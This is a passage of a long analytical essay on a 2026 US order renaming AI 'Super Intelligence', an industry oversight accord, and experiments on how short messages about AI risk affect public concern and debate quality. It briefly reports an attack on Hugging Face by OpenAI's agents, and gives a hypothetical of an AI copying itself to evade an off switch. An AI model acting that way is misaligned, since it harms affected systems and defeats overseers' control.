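In the speech renaming AI, Trump's main complaint was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes him telling the assembly, "It is not fake. It's actually amazing." Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report, adds that in the same speech he accused people who warn about the climate of having changed "global warming" to "climate change" when the facts went against them.

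Trump signed the order on 29 September. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives a more formal reason for the new name, which is that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the old name came into use. It doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety" or "danger". People who fear AI agree that its capabilities are growing fast, but they conclude that somebody must control it, while the order concludes that there are "limitless opportunities".

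1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language account of the accompanying White House fact sheet, reports that the White House also expected the new name to keep agencies focused on expanding what the technology can do and where people use it. So the administration thought a name could direct attention. Journalists mostly saw the change as an attempt to improve AI's poor reputation, at a time when 71 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails.

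Trump's posts about the name go much further than the order does.

| Wording | Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents | Order, section 2 | Binds federal agencies as far as the law allows |
| "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI | Order, section 3 | Applies until the president or Congress replaces it |
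| The president's science adviser must propose a new definition within 60 days | Order, section 3 | Binds the adviser, but only Congress can change the law |
| The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms | Order, section 1 | A policy without a penalty |
| Anyone who uses the old term is "THE ENEMY" | Trump's post of 8 October | None |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) will make the new term mandatory | Trump's post of 28 November | None unless the SEC acts |

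Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old wording. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private parties. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals to federal agencies, because it is unclear what it means for an agency not to "acknowledge" a term. A company that cites an existing law may want to use the old name, which still appears in the law.

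The threatened SEC mandate is also weaker than it sounds. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission could issue guidance or send queries to companies that use the wrong term in their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and a court might find that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech.

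### The accord and the dialogue with China

Trump signed a second document on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and unintended hacking
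- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump said the companies are "going to police themselves" (Goel, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*). He called the accord morally binding, which means no court will enforce it directly. Arnold & Porter point out that a company could still face legal action for misleading people if it publicly makes such a promise and breaks it. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

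The accord puts the new name at the head of a list of safeguards against hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, which counts against the view that the name exists to hide the danger. But the order doesn't refer to the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the companies were warning that technology was outpacing their safeguards, and that the president had responded by changing its name and asking them to regulate themselves. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, a Vietnamese report, includes his remarks.

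The name spread to other official bodies. In September Trump had promised an "AI Force", but on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force instead, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and Emil Michael of the Pentagon (Anews, 2026, *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy*). Bessent was reportedly among the officials most worried about AI, while Michael had dismissed the September warnings, so we can infer little from the force's name about what its members think of the risk.

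Four days before the order, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios and Reuters reported. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, but its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under the order's definition, the two names cover the same technology. But a reader who knows the word from Nick Bostrom would expect the American name to mean talks about machines that outthink everybody, while the Chinese name could also cover facial recognition or spam.

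### What "ban superintelligence" now means

The order takes its definition from a federal statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set. A program that suggests films meets this definition, so it counts as Super Intelligence for the executive branch. Business Today's *Trump calls people using term ‘Artificial Intelligence’ ‘THE ENEMY’* notes that a legal definition doesn't show that today's systems are superintelligent in the technical sense.

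Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Trump said at the United Nations that whoever wins Super Intelligence wins. Trump's term covers nearly everything the AI industry sells, while Sanders's refers to a machine that nobody is known to have built. The two terms sound the same and differ in print only by a space and two capital letters, so a radio listener could easily think that Sanders wants to abolish the thing that Trump wants America to lead in.

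The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, avoids this confusion in one part but not in another. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a pause for systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, until a federal review process is running. That threshold stays the same whatever the president calls the technology. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The threshold also covers some systems already on sale, so the pause would affect existing companies at once.

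The scope of the permanent ban depends on the meaning of the word, which the Common Dreams summary of the bill does not define. If the law used the older meaning, the ban would not cover the film program. But most voters will hear only the bill's title, and an opponent could use the government's own vocabulary to claim that Sanders would ban medical software and imprison its makers for up to 20 years, the maximum penalty Landes gives. The word "artificial" in the title gives the sponsors some protection, because Trump has abolished that word. The sponsors also want a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would be an awkward name for an executive department while Trump's order stands.

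The ambiguity may not last. The science adviser's proposal was due on 28 November, and the order calls for a definition that reflects the impressive capabilities described in its first section. Such a definition could exclude simple programs and bring the official meaning closer to the older one. It could also increase the ambiguity by attaching the word to the best models of 2026. Either way, Congress would have to agree, and Democrats won both chambers in November.

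### Who uses the new name

Federal agencies have mostly complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it was updating its language. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that the SEC held a roundtable under the new name on 9 November, that the Food and Drug Administration adopted the name in public communications a week later, and that the Commerce Department used it in a notice about exports. But the order's official web page, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), had the menu entry "Lead the World in AI".

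Few people outside the government have adopted the new term. The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists Meta and Musk among the exceptions. Musk corrected himself after saying "AI" at a White House event, and he has pledged to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Meta's case is less clear, because it promised "personal superintelligence" more than a year before the order, and Wang used the word in its older sense in November. Kommersant's *Трамп назвал врагами тех, кто использует термин «искусственный интеллект»* (2026) relays a Politico report in which people in the technology sector expected the term to last only in their dealings with the White House.

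The best-known refusal came from Fox News. On 28 November Trump attacked the presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". She kept saying "AI" on her programme and remarked that "the questions are still the same" whatever people call it. Her colleague Brit Hume defended her, and the former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene posted "Artificial Intelligence" five times. Most of these critics objected to a president telling people which words to use. In IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, the *Reason* reporter Billy Binion compares this to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives. By the end of November the SEC had announced no rule.

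Academics objected to the word itself. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics in Melbourne, told the BBC that the term exaggerates what AI can do now. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing".

Trump held a vote on the name, but the name that was chosen wasn't among the options. No pollster seems to have asked Americans about it. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent held that view in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. The poll came out nine days after the order, so it is little use for judging the order's effect.

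### Does the name make the danger seem normal?

An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that if the White House, federal agencies and the largest companies all talk about superintelligence as something America should build, people will stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to win. The article adds that campaigners spent years using the word "superintelligence" for a dangerous future threshold. A warning that superintelligence is coming sounds less alarming once the president has declared that its era is here.

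This is a reasonable prediction, but the article contains no evidence that anybody has become less worried. Talk of a race is also older than the name. The administration's July 2025 plan was titled *Winning the Race* and still said "AI". The name could even make people more worried, because someone who knows superintelligence only from the book by Yudkowsky and Soares may be frightened to hear that the government already has it.

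Researchers could test the argument by giving two random groups the same warning, using "artificial intelligence" for one group and "Super Intelligence" for the other, and measuring how worried they are. A single reading may not be enough, though, because people get used to a word over months. A survey that follows the same people through 2027 would be better, especially if it recorded how often they come across the new name.

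The claim about the lost warning is easier to check. Researchers could ask Americans and Britons whether governments should ban superintelligence, and tell half of each group that the word means AI far beyond the best human minds. British officials still say "AI", so if Trump's usage has changed what Americans understand by "superintelligence", the definition should shift American answers more than British ones.

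## What experiments show about short messages on AI risk

To measure the effect of a phrase, researchers randomly assign people to read texts that differ only in that phrase, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. Nobody seems to have done this yet with "doomer" or "Super Intelligence", but researchers have tested short warnings about AI since at least 2020. Participants usually read a text once on a survey website and answer questions a few minutes later.

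The questions measure four different things, which people often confuse:

- belief: how likely somebody thinks a catastrophe is
- concern: how much she worries about it
- salience: how important she ranks it against other issues
- willingness to act: whether she would, say, sign a petition or contact her representative

A message can change people's belief in AI risk, their concern about it, or the priority they give it without changing the other two. Jonathan Liu, the software developer who put the chance of doom at around 50 percent and smiled about it, believed in the risk but had little concern. In the Rethink Priorities survey, most Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, but about two thirds hardly worried about AI in daily life. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured separately how likely the audience at the event thought the danger was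 and how much priority they thought it deserved.

None of the four assesses the quality of debate. A person could become more worried, rank AI above inflation and sign a petition without understanding the argument any better.

### One sentence or four hundred words

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a one-sentence warning on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that, according to some people, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", a warning close to what Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014. Others read a hopeful sentence, both sentences or neither. They all rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

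Average support was 2.41 among people who read the warning, 2.59 among those who read the hopeful sentence, and 2.50 among those who read neither. The only clear difference was between the warning and the hopeful sentence. The difference between reading the warning and reading neither was small enough to be chance.

Some participants also saw pictures. Pictures of a Terminator robot and another film villain made no clear difference by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, when they appeared with the warning. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. The villain pictures seem to have reinforced the warning rather than making the danger look silly, as some people worry Terminator pictures do. However, the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released.

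Bingaman and colleagues suspected that a longer text would do more. Researchers at Georgia State University tested one in May 2024, and *Science Communication* published the experiment in 2025. Some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read an equally long one on its risks, and a control group read only a definition. The analysis covered about 3,000 people. Both articles dealt with the same topics. For example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, and the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write.

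The gloomy article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers' expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life also worsened by 0.80 points. Their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI rose by 0.31. The hopeful article had smaller effects, raising support for development by 0.24.

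The article lowered support by about 11 percent of the scale, compared with 2 percent for the one-sentence warning. This doesn't show that long warnings persuade better than short ones, because the two experiments differed in much more than length. The sentence mentioned the end of humanity, while the article was largely about schools, hospitals and work. The article also combined several risks, so the researchers couldn't tell which of them had affected people's views. They excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it, which can't be done with readers outside an experiment. A test of length itself would have to present the same claim in 20 words to one group and in 400 to another.

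Other experiments on risk and progress are less relevant here. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 862 people in Germany read an article that presented AI in terms of either risk or progress. The article about progress increased its readers' trust in AI, but a person can trust a chatbot to explain science and still fear what later AI systems will do.

### The distraction hypothesis

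*Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that stories about doomsday were hindering serious discussion of present harms. One version of this worry is that people who hear about extinction will care less about bias, fraud or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

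The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, the website that Rethink Priorities also used.

One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

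If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The corrected p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably look true by luck, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

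| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
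| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the first experiment, the same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, rather than distracting them from those harms. Perhaps reading that a technology is dangerous makes people think worse of it in general.

The best evidence for the critics is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third, larger experiment. Half the people in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the effect could be limited to Britain, though I can't think of a good reason why it would be.

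People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd, because the end of humanity would be worse than biased hiring, however widespread. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports more sensible ratings from 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts, who were asked about 18 risks. Both groups considered the existential risks much less likely than the economic or ethical ones, but much greater in impact. People in the Zurich experiments may have rated the impact of anything bad as high. If so, the impact ratings are a poor guide to priorities, including the drop of 0.42.

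A more basic limit is that people could rate both kinds of risk highly, since a high rating for one doesn't require a low rating for the other. Distraction matters most where resources are limited. A foundation can't spend the same money on a team studying AI takeover and a team studying bias. A regulator has only so many inspectors, and an editor has one front page. Talk about extinction could lead any of them to neglect present harms even if it had no such effect on ordinary readers, and a survey of readers wouldn't measure that. Researchers would have to examine grants, inspectors' workloads and editors' decisions.

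The experiments also measure the effect of five headlines over a few minutes, whereas critics who complain about distraction usually mean years of coverage. But the Zurich results do undermine the simplest form of their claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses some of it up.

### How to score a message as "mobilising"

Extinction headlines may not move anyone to act, even if they do no harm to other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They think extinction is a real danger and want strict rules, so they had no motive to make the subject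 look weak. But they run campaigns, and they had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes from their own survey that June, so they describe the later test as validation.

They ran that test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans and 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. A message's score rises when people pick it as most likely and falls when they pick it as least likely, so a message picked equally often as each scores around zero.

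Of the themes tested, jobs did best, children also did very well, and existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most parts of the population, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything important. It is less good at measuring mobilisation, because respondents have to call some messages the best and others the worst even if they would sign a petition about any of the 18, or have never signed anything. Nobody was given a petition to sign, so the scores reflect people's predictions about which message would move them more.

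People in the Seismic team's own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore not lead to much political action.

Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. A single line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," greatly lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero. A better message might raise the average for extinction by as much.

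The title's contrast between catastrophic and concrete also doesn't quite match the results. Weapons of mass destruction, a standard example of a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that security worries at the time raised the score. Even so, people responded better to a catastrophe they could already picture than to some everyday harms.

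In the June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Various polls also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent, so the level of concern barely differs between these themes. But concern is different from salience, and when people ranked problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The ranking suggests that voters would mostly vote on other issues, though a politician who saw only the levels of concern might think AI could decide an election.

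### Why extinction might fail

The Seismic team proposes three psychological causes. First, people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The team suggests that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention for its boldness and then provoke this reaction.

Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Someone who expects AI to improve by the same amount each year will find a scenario such as *AI 2027* absurd. Third, an AI takeover is abstract. People remember information better when they can connect it with themselves (the self-reference effect), and nobody has been through an AI takeover.

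The first cause, fear of death, fits the team's own evidence badly. Their best example of a story that moved people is the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them after years near zero. That story is also about death, so this fear can't be what puts people off. The third cause, the self-reference effect, explains the difference better, because any parent can imagine losing a child. But that effect is mainly a finding about memory, and remembering a story doesn't necessarily lead people to contact their representative.

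Nuclear war is a harder case for all three causes. Millions of Americans watched the television film *The Day After* in 1983, and the team agrees that it made the issue more salient, even though it was about mass death. They reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger real, and that many viewers still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a fair answer, but if it is right, extinction is a weak theme only as long as people can't connect AI with anything that has happened.

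Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred the three causes from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence from experiments on AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) comes closer to testing the third. The researchers used AI to help people write personalised scenarios about distant policy risks, and these made the risks feel closer than ready-made stories did. This sense of closeness may explain the other changes in people's answers, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so they can't be sure. They also warn that a story about one person's life can hide its political causes, and that adding detail doesn't always make a scenario more credible.

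Fatalism is another possible cause. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about social issues, tested metaphors and other ways of presenting AI on 8,255 Americans, using interviews, group discussions and survey experiments (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI differently. The institute's main interest is bias and marginalised communities, so the advice may not carry over to extinction. It does suggest a problem for any slogan that people hear as a prophecy, as *Reason*'s reviewer heard the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

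### September 2026 as a test

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which warned of extinction, drew over 100 million views, and senators from both parties took it up within days.

In a footnote, they suggested that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message of existential risk. That now looks wrong, because many people engaged with Coxon's message.

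The rest of the Seismic team's case holds up better. Views measure attention, and senators aren't the public, so neither proves that ordinary people did anything. Many Americans were also already angry about data centres and electricity prices, which fits the team's argument that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem. The team's test also took place before the summer's incidents.

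Both results could also be right. MaxDiff ranks messages against each other, so extinction could have been the weakest of six themes and still strong enough to start a political argument once a credible insider raised it.

### Company heads or a real incident

Unlike scores, focus groups can suggest why a message fails. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Engagious, an opinion research firm, recruited conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

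In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public, so the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it before, and many were horrified. People who had dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

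Engagious had expected that starting with problems people already recognised, such as jobs and harm to children, would earn enough credibility to introduce the risk of catastrophe. But in July, people also needed an example of something that had gone wrong. This suggests that talking about jobs may not be enough by itself to make people worry about extinction.

This also bears on the 2023 extinction statement, which relied on the names of its signatories. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most newsworthy, but conservatives in these groups were unimpressed by such men's fears. They might have responded differently to scientists with nothing to sell.

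These groups are much weaker evidence than the Zurich experiments. Focus groups are small and qualitative, and their participants aren't chosen to represent the country. Engagious doesn't report group sizes, dial scores or a client's name. Participants weren't randomly assigned to hear about the executives or the incident, and both the news and other parts of the script changed between the two rounds. The new script replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the complaint that it is dehumanising, which people liked better. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films, from *2001* to *Terminator*, and Engagious thinks the admission may have given them a familiar reference point. The incident was probably the most important change, but this design can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

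### Fear, policy and action

In the July groups, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. This is encouraging for the Seismic team, whose plan doesn't require anyone to believe that AI could cause extinction. The team hopes that a scandal over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but concedes that it might lead only to age limits.

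*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did find a difference between worried and unworried people. Participants chose between hypothetical packages of AI rules. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred rules aimed at safety over rules aimed at innovation by a much larger margin than those who saw little risk. The two groups differed less on who should do the regulating. These results can fit with the earlier finding, because nearly everyone may accept a kill switch while only worried people would give up much innovation for safety. But the study didn't randomly make some people more worried, so it can't show whether a frightening message would change anyone's choice.

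The *Science Communication* experiment is better suited to that question. The gloomy article increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on people's expectations. The hopeful article didn't reduce that support. People who already want regulation may not need much persuading, and good news alone may not change their minds.

Saying that one supports a policy is also easier than acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) addressed this gap between intention and behaviour. Participants discussed a petition and an organisation with a chatbot, for about five turns on average in the first study, which is more than a campaigner can fit into a headline. A second study compared eight ways of getting people to act, including arousing moral outrage, telling participants that they were the kind of people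 who act on their values, and helping them decide when, where and how they would act.

Wording still mattered when Engagious asked about policy. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but they liked specific measures much more than the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some doubted that companies would obey the measures or that the government could enforce them.

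## Whether shorter messages make debate shallower

The woman in the focus group who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?" raised a serious objection in four words, but she didn't explain why a regulator might fail. Whether such a remark makes a discussion deeper or shallower depends on what depth means, and political scientists have tried to define it in a way they can measure.

### How to score a debate

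The best-known measure of debate quality is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for scoring speeches in parliament. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) calls it popular and lists several alternatives, including an index of how well people listen and a 20-dimension score for online comments.

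Coders who use the index give each speech or post several marks. The mark for justification ranges from 0 to 3. According to the coding instructions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a speaker gets 1 for a reason she doesn't properly connect to her demand, 2 for one complete explanation, and 3 for at least two. Coders also mark her respect towards the groups a policy affects and, separately, towards other people's proposals. For each, she gets 0 if she makes only negative remarks, 1 if she stays neutral, and 2 if she makes at least one positive remark. They also mark how she treats counterarguments, and she gets 0 if she ignores them. Some researchers add a mark for reciprocity, which is 1 if she responds to a specific point somebody made earlier and 0 if she doesn't.

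Suppose someone posts that a pause in AI development is unnecessary because people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and two people reply in 125 characters each. One writes, "Wake up! These companies are gambling with your kids' lives and you want to let them. Pause AI now, before it kills everyone." The other writes, "An off switch is a fair idea, but a clever AI could copy itself elsewhere first. A pause would give us time to test for that."

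| Mark | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0 to 3) | 1: a reason, but no account of how a pause would help | 2: one complete explanation |
| Respect for groups (0 to 2) | 0: only attacks the companies | 1: neutral |
| Respect for the other proposal (0 to 2) | 0: only scorn | 2: calls it "a fair idea" |
| Counterargument | 0: ignores the off switch | Above 0: answers it |
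| Reciprocity (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 |

The second reply scores higher on every mark without using more characters. But it would be hard to get 3 points for justification at that length, because that score requires two complete explanations. The index therefore slightly favours longer messages by design, and anyone who finds that long posts score higher should allow for this.

Coders can also disagree. A strict one might give the first reply 0 for justification because it considers "before it kills everyone" a bare assertion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), three AI models scored 630 contributions to debates that one of them had written. The other two agreed fairly well on respect and reciprocity, but their agreement on justification was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Monologues also scored at least as high as the debates on justification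 and respect, so high scores on those two measures don't show that participants were listening to each other.

A high score also doesn't mean that anybody was right. Under the rules in *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), a computerised version of the index, coders judge how people present a claim, not whether it is valid, unless it is blatantly false. They also count a question as substantive only if it comes with reasons, so the woman in the focus group would have scored nothing.

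Nobody seems to have scored the public debate on AI risk in this way. The nearest study is *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning to look for where optimists and pessimists disagree. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When the researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, they found 19,499 divergences, or about two per pair. Arguments about jobs produced fewer than one per pair. People who disagree about existential risk therefore seem to disagree on more points than people who disagree about jobs, and that is hard to convey in a short post. The study doesn't measure whether the speakers reasoned well or respected each other. Evidence on length has to come from other subjects.

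### When Twitter doubled its limit

In November 2017 Twitter raised the maximum tweet length from 140 to 280 characters. This natural experiment let researchers compare political talk before and after the change.

*Brevity is the Soul of Twitter* (Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes, 2019) analysed 358,242 replies to American politicians posted between January 2017 and March 2018. The researchers trained software to recognise three kinds of reply. Uncivil replies contained abuse, racist slurs or threats. Justified replies gave information or personal views, usually with a link to a source. Constructive replies checked facts, proposed solutions or tried to resolve a conflict. The researchers also counted replies that showed empathy and respect for other people's views.

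After the change, users wrote more civil and constructive replies and justified their opinions more often, but they showed less empathy and respect. In Good Authority's *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*, the researchers describe the new replies as more formal. On the Discourse Quality Index, the replies would score higher for justification and lower for respect, so it isn't obvious that the debate improved overall. The loss of empathy looks like an unintended consequence of the redesign. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same change, points out that platform redesigns can have such consequences.

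The effects were small. The researchers estimated that the average quality of a day's discussion changed by just over 1 percent. According to Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean*, people who used the extra space were about 1.5 percentage points more civil. Only 4 percent of the messages were uncivil, which left little room for improvement. Yphtach Lelkes, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people with little space tend to be abrupt, but with more space "you can tell them why to screw off." However, people who choose to write long tweets may be more patient to begin with.

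He also accepted that the software counted evidence without checking its quality, so a reply with a misleading statistic could pass as justified. The study also covers only a switch from very short messages to slightly longer ones, so we can't learn much from it about the difference between a slogan and a book.

Comparing platforms is a poor way to test how message length affects debate because platforms differ in too many other ways, as Lelkes warns in Annenberg School for Communication's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*. For example, *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) found justification in 64.2 percent of sampled Twitter posts but in only 30.4 percent of those from Reddit, where people can write at much greater length. This doesn't establish that short posts contain more reasoning, because the Reddit sample included a highly moderated forum where people ask others to change their minds,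 while the Twitter sample consisted of much more hostile exchanges.

### What people cut

The Twitter study compares different messages by different people. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2019) tests what shortening does to the same message. The researchers took 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters, written by people with few followers, and paid online workers to shorten each one to eight different lengths without losing its meaning. They checked the results with comprehension questions. Other workers then saw the original next to a shortened version and guessed which would get more retweets, casting 27,000 votes in all.

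Correcting typos alone might make a tweet more popular, so the researchers also included versions only one to five characters shorter. These beat the original for 65 percent of the tweets. Larger cuts did better still, up to 30 to 40 percent of the length, and cuts of 10 to 20 percent did best. Workers who visited social media every day liked the short versions most, while those who read books every day liked them least.

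Shortening a message slightly helps, but the slogans and labels in the AI debate are far shorter than a slightly trimmed message. Workers who had to cut a tweet to 36 to 40 characters found it practically impossible to keep the meaning. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is even shorter, at 34 characters including spaces.

The best evidence for the critics of brevity is which words the workers cut. "Because" and "therefore" were among the words most typical of the long originals. Workers kept words about thinking, such as "know" and "maybe", no more often than fillers such as "the". They kept emotional words more often, retaining 64 percent of those for negative emotions and 54 percent of those for positive ones. Carlsmith's argument would also lose its reasons and expressions of doubt if somebody tried to fit it on a placard.

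The workers chose which words to cut, so this part of the study was not a controlled experiment. A message can also give a reason without using the word "because", as in "Don't touch it, it's hot."

A message can also become more popular while losing some of its content. In one of the original tweets, someone wrote that they had begun to recover from an addiction after sharing a secret, that addiction is not always easy, and that watching *Buffy* helps in weak moments. A version about a third as long left out the difficulty of addiction but got 54 percent of the votes when compared with the original.

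The votes measure what people expect others to share, not how well a message contributes to a debate. In a pilot study, workers who preferred the longer version gave reasons more closely related to debate, mentioning its context, completeness and potential to start a discussion.

### People who read only the preview

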